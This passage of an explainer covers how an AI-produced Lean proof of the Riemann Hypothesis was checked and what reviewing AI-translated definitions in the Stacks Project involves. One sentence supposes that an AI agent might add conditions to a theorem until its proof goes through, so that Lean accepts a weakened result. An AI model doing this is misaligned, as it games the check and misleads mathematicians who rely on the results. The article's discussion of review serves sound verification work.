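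According to the joint statement, con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

The theorem behind such a claim has roughly this form:

```lean
theorem check_sound (file : Export) (h : check file = true) : Correct file
```

Here `check` is the checking program. The theorem is that if the program accepts a file, the file is correct. As with any formal statement, someone has to read the definition of `Correct`, because the theorem would be trivial if every file counted as correct.

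`Correct` could mean that every step in the file follows Lean's rules. The theorem would then rule out programming mistakes, such as the missing check that the Collatz file exploited, but not a contradiction in the rules themselves. A stronger definition would require the file's theorems to be true in a mathematical model of Lean's logic. `False` isn't true in any such model, so the program could never accept a proof of it. Mint describes the proofs as addressing concerns about flaws in Lean's logic, which suggests the stronger definition.

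The stronger version needs an assumption that Lean can't prove. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system as powerful as Lean can't prove its own consistency. A correctness proof written in Lean must therefore either make such an assumption or restrict the checker to part of Lean's logic, for example to proofs that use a limited number of universe levels. Logicians have shown that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory plus axioms for certain very large infinite sets is consistent. Some work in algebraic geometry already uses such sets, so the assumption isn't exotic for a number theorist.

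A correctness proof also depends on practical assumptions. It normally covers only the program's source code, so users still have to trust the compiler, the computer that runs the program, and the part that reads the exported text, unless the proof covers that part. Some checker also had to accept the correctness proof. If that was Lean's kernel, a kernel bug could in principle have let a flawed proof through. But this would affect the Riemann Hypothesis only if the "verified" program had a bug that made it wrongly accept Alpöge's proof, and nanoda had wrongly accepted it too.

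Xataka reports that Sutherland told Scientific American the chance of anything being wrong was approximately zero. That seems fair, because a false result would have to pass a comparison with a statement that mathematicians had published over a year earlier, and then pass several checkers with different designs.

### Understanding, publication and the prize

The certificate let mathematicians trust the theorem without being able to explain it. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Conrad's complaint is about how mathematicians should behave, and it doesn't count against the result because none of the checks depended on Alpöge's understanding.

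Conrad had supervised the doctoral thesis of Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician who had spent almost twelve years on a different proof, without AI. Masullo's unfinished draft of more than 900 pages came out on the same day. Conrad considers it credible and without major gaps, but Masullo says it isn't fit for submission, and other mathematicians are still working through it. Checking the draft could take a long time. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on it and were only "99%" sure it was correct. Hales later led a project to check the proof by computer, which took from 2003 to 2014.

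The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was checked by computer before it was explained. Alpöge predicted in his announcement, which thezvi reproduces at length, that the argument would be "massively simplified, likely immediately". On 25 November a team at Anthropic released a formal proof of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. The shorter code needs its own checks, but reviewers can use the same one-line statement.

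Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has also begun publishing guides to the mathematics. Readers will have to check these separately, because a written explanation can differ from the Lean proof it describes, as OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations did.

The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the hypothesis as "Unsolved" on 22 November, according to unwire.hk. The institute considers awarding its million-dollar prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two more years have passed, and mathematicians worldwide generally accept the solution. The prize therefore can't be awarded before late 2028. These rules give people time to study the proof and don't imply that the institute doubts it.

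### When AI also writes the definitions

Alpöge's code must contain many intermediate definitions and lemmas. Some of the definitions may not match their names, but this doesn't affect whether the code proves the Riemann Hypothesis, because the final statement doesn't mention them. A mismatch would matter to a mathematician who wanted to reuse one of the intermediate lemmas elsewhere.

Another project from November 2026 was intended for reuse. The AI company Axiom Math announced that its agents had translated the Stacks Project, a large open reference work on algebraic geometry, into Lean. Johan de Jong of Columbia University started the Stacks Project in 2005. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the reference work has about 7,654 pages and the Lean translation about 16 million lines. That is roughly 2,100 lines of Lean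 per page.

The two projects are similar in size, but reviewers of the Stacks code have to check more than one line, because every definition and theorem in it is supposed to mean the same thing as the corresponding passage in the Stacks Project. A comparator can't check this until someone has written or reviewed all the reference statements.

A small mistake could go a long way. An *ideal* in a ring such as the integers is a set of elements that stays closed under addition and under multiplication by anything in the ring. The even integers are one example. A ring is *Noetherian* if, for each ideal, some finite list of elements generates the whole ideal. Suppose an agent's definition applied this test only to ideals that consist of the multiples of a single element. Every ring would then be Noetherian, because that one element is already a finite list. Hilbert's basis theorem, which says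 that polynomials over a Noetherian ring form another Noetherian ring, would have a one-line proof. (Mathlib has the right definition of this concept, but the Stacks Project covers many that are far more specialised.)

The connections between results offer some protection. In a genuine Noetherian ring, every increasing chain of ideals eventually stops growing. Some rings have chains that grow forever, so this theorem would be false under the faulty definition. An agent that tried to prove it would get stuck and might discover the mistake. But the agent could also add conditions to the theorem until the proof went through, and Lean would accept the result.

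Ashwin Swaminathan of Axiom Math says that researchers now have a foundation for verifying new work in algebraic geometry. The company also hopes that AI agents will build on the code. Such reuse makes review more urgent, because a new theorem that uses a faulty definition will be faulty too, even if its own proof is correct.

At ten minutes a page, one person would need almost 1,300 hours to compare the whole Stacks Project with its Lean version. Reviewers could start with the definitions that the most results depend on, and test them with examples and non-examples. A mathematician who wants to use just one theorem needs to read only the definitions that its statement relies on, directly or indirectly, and a program can list them.
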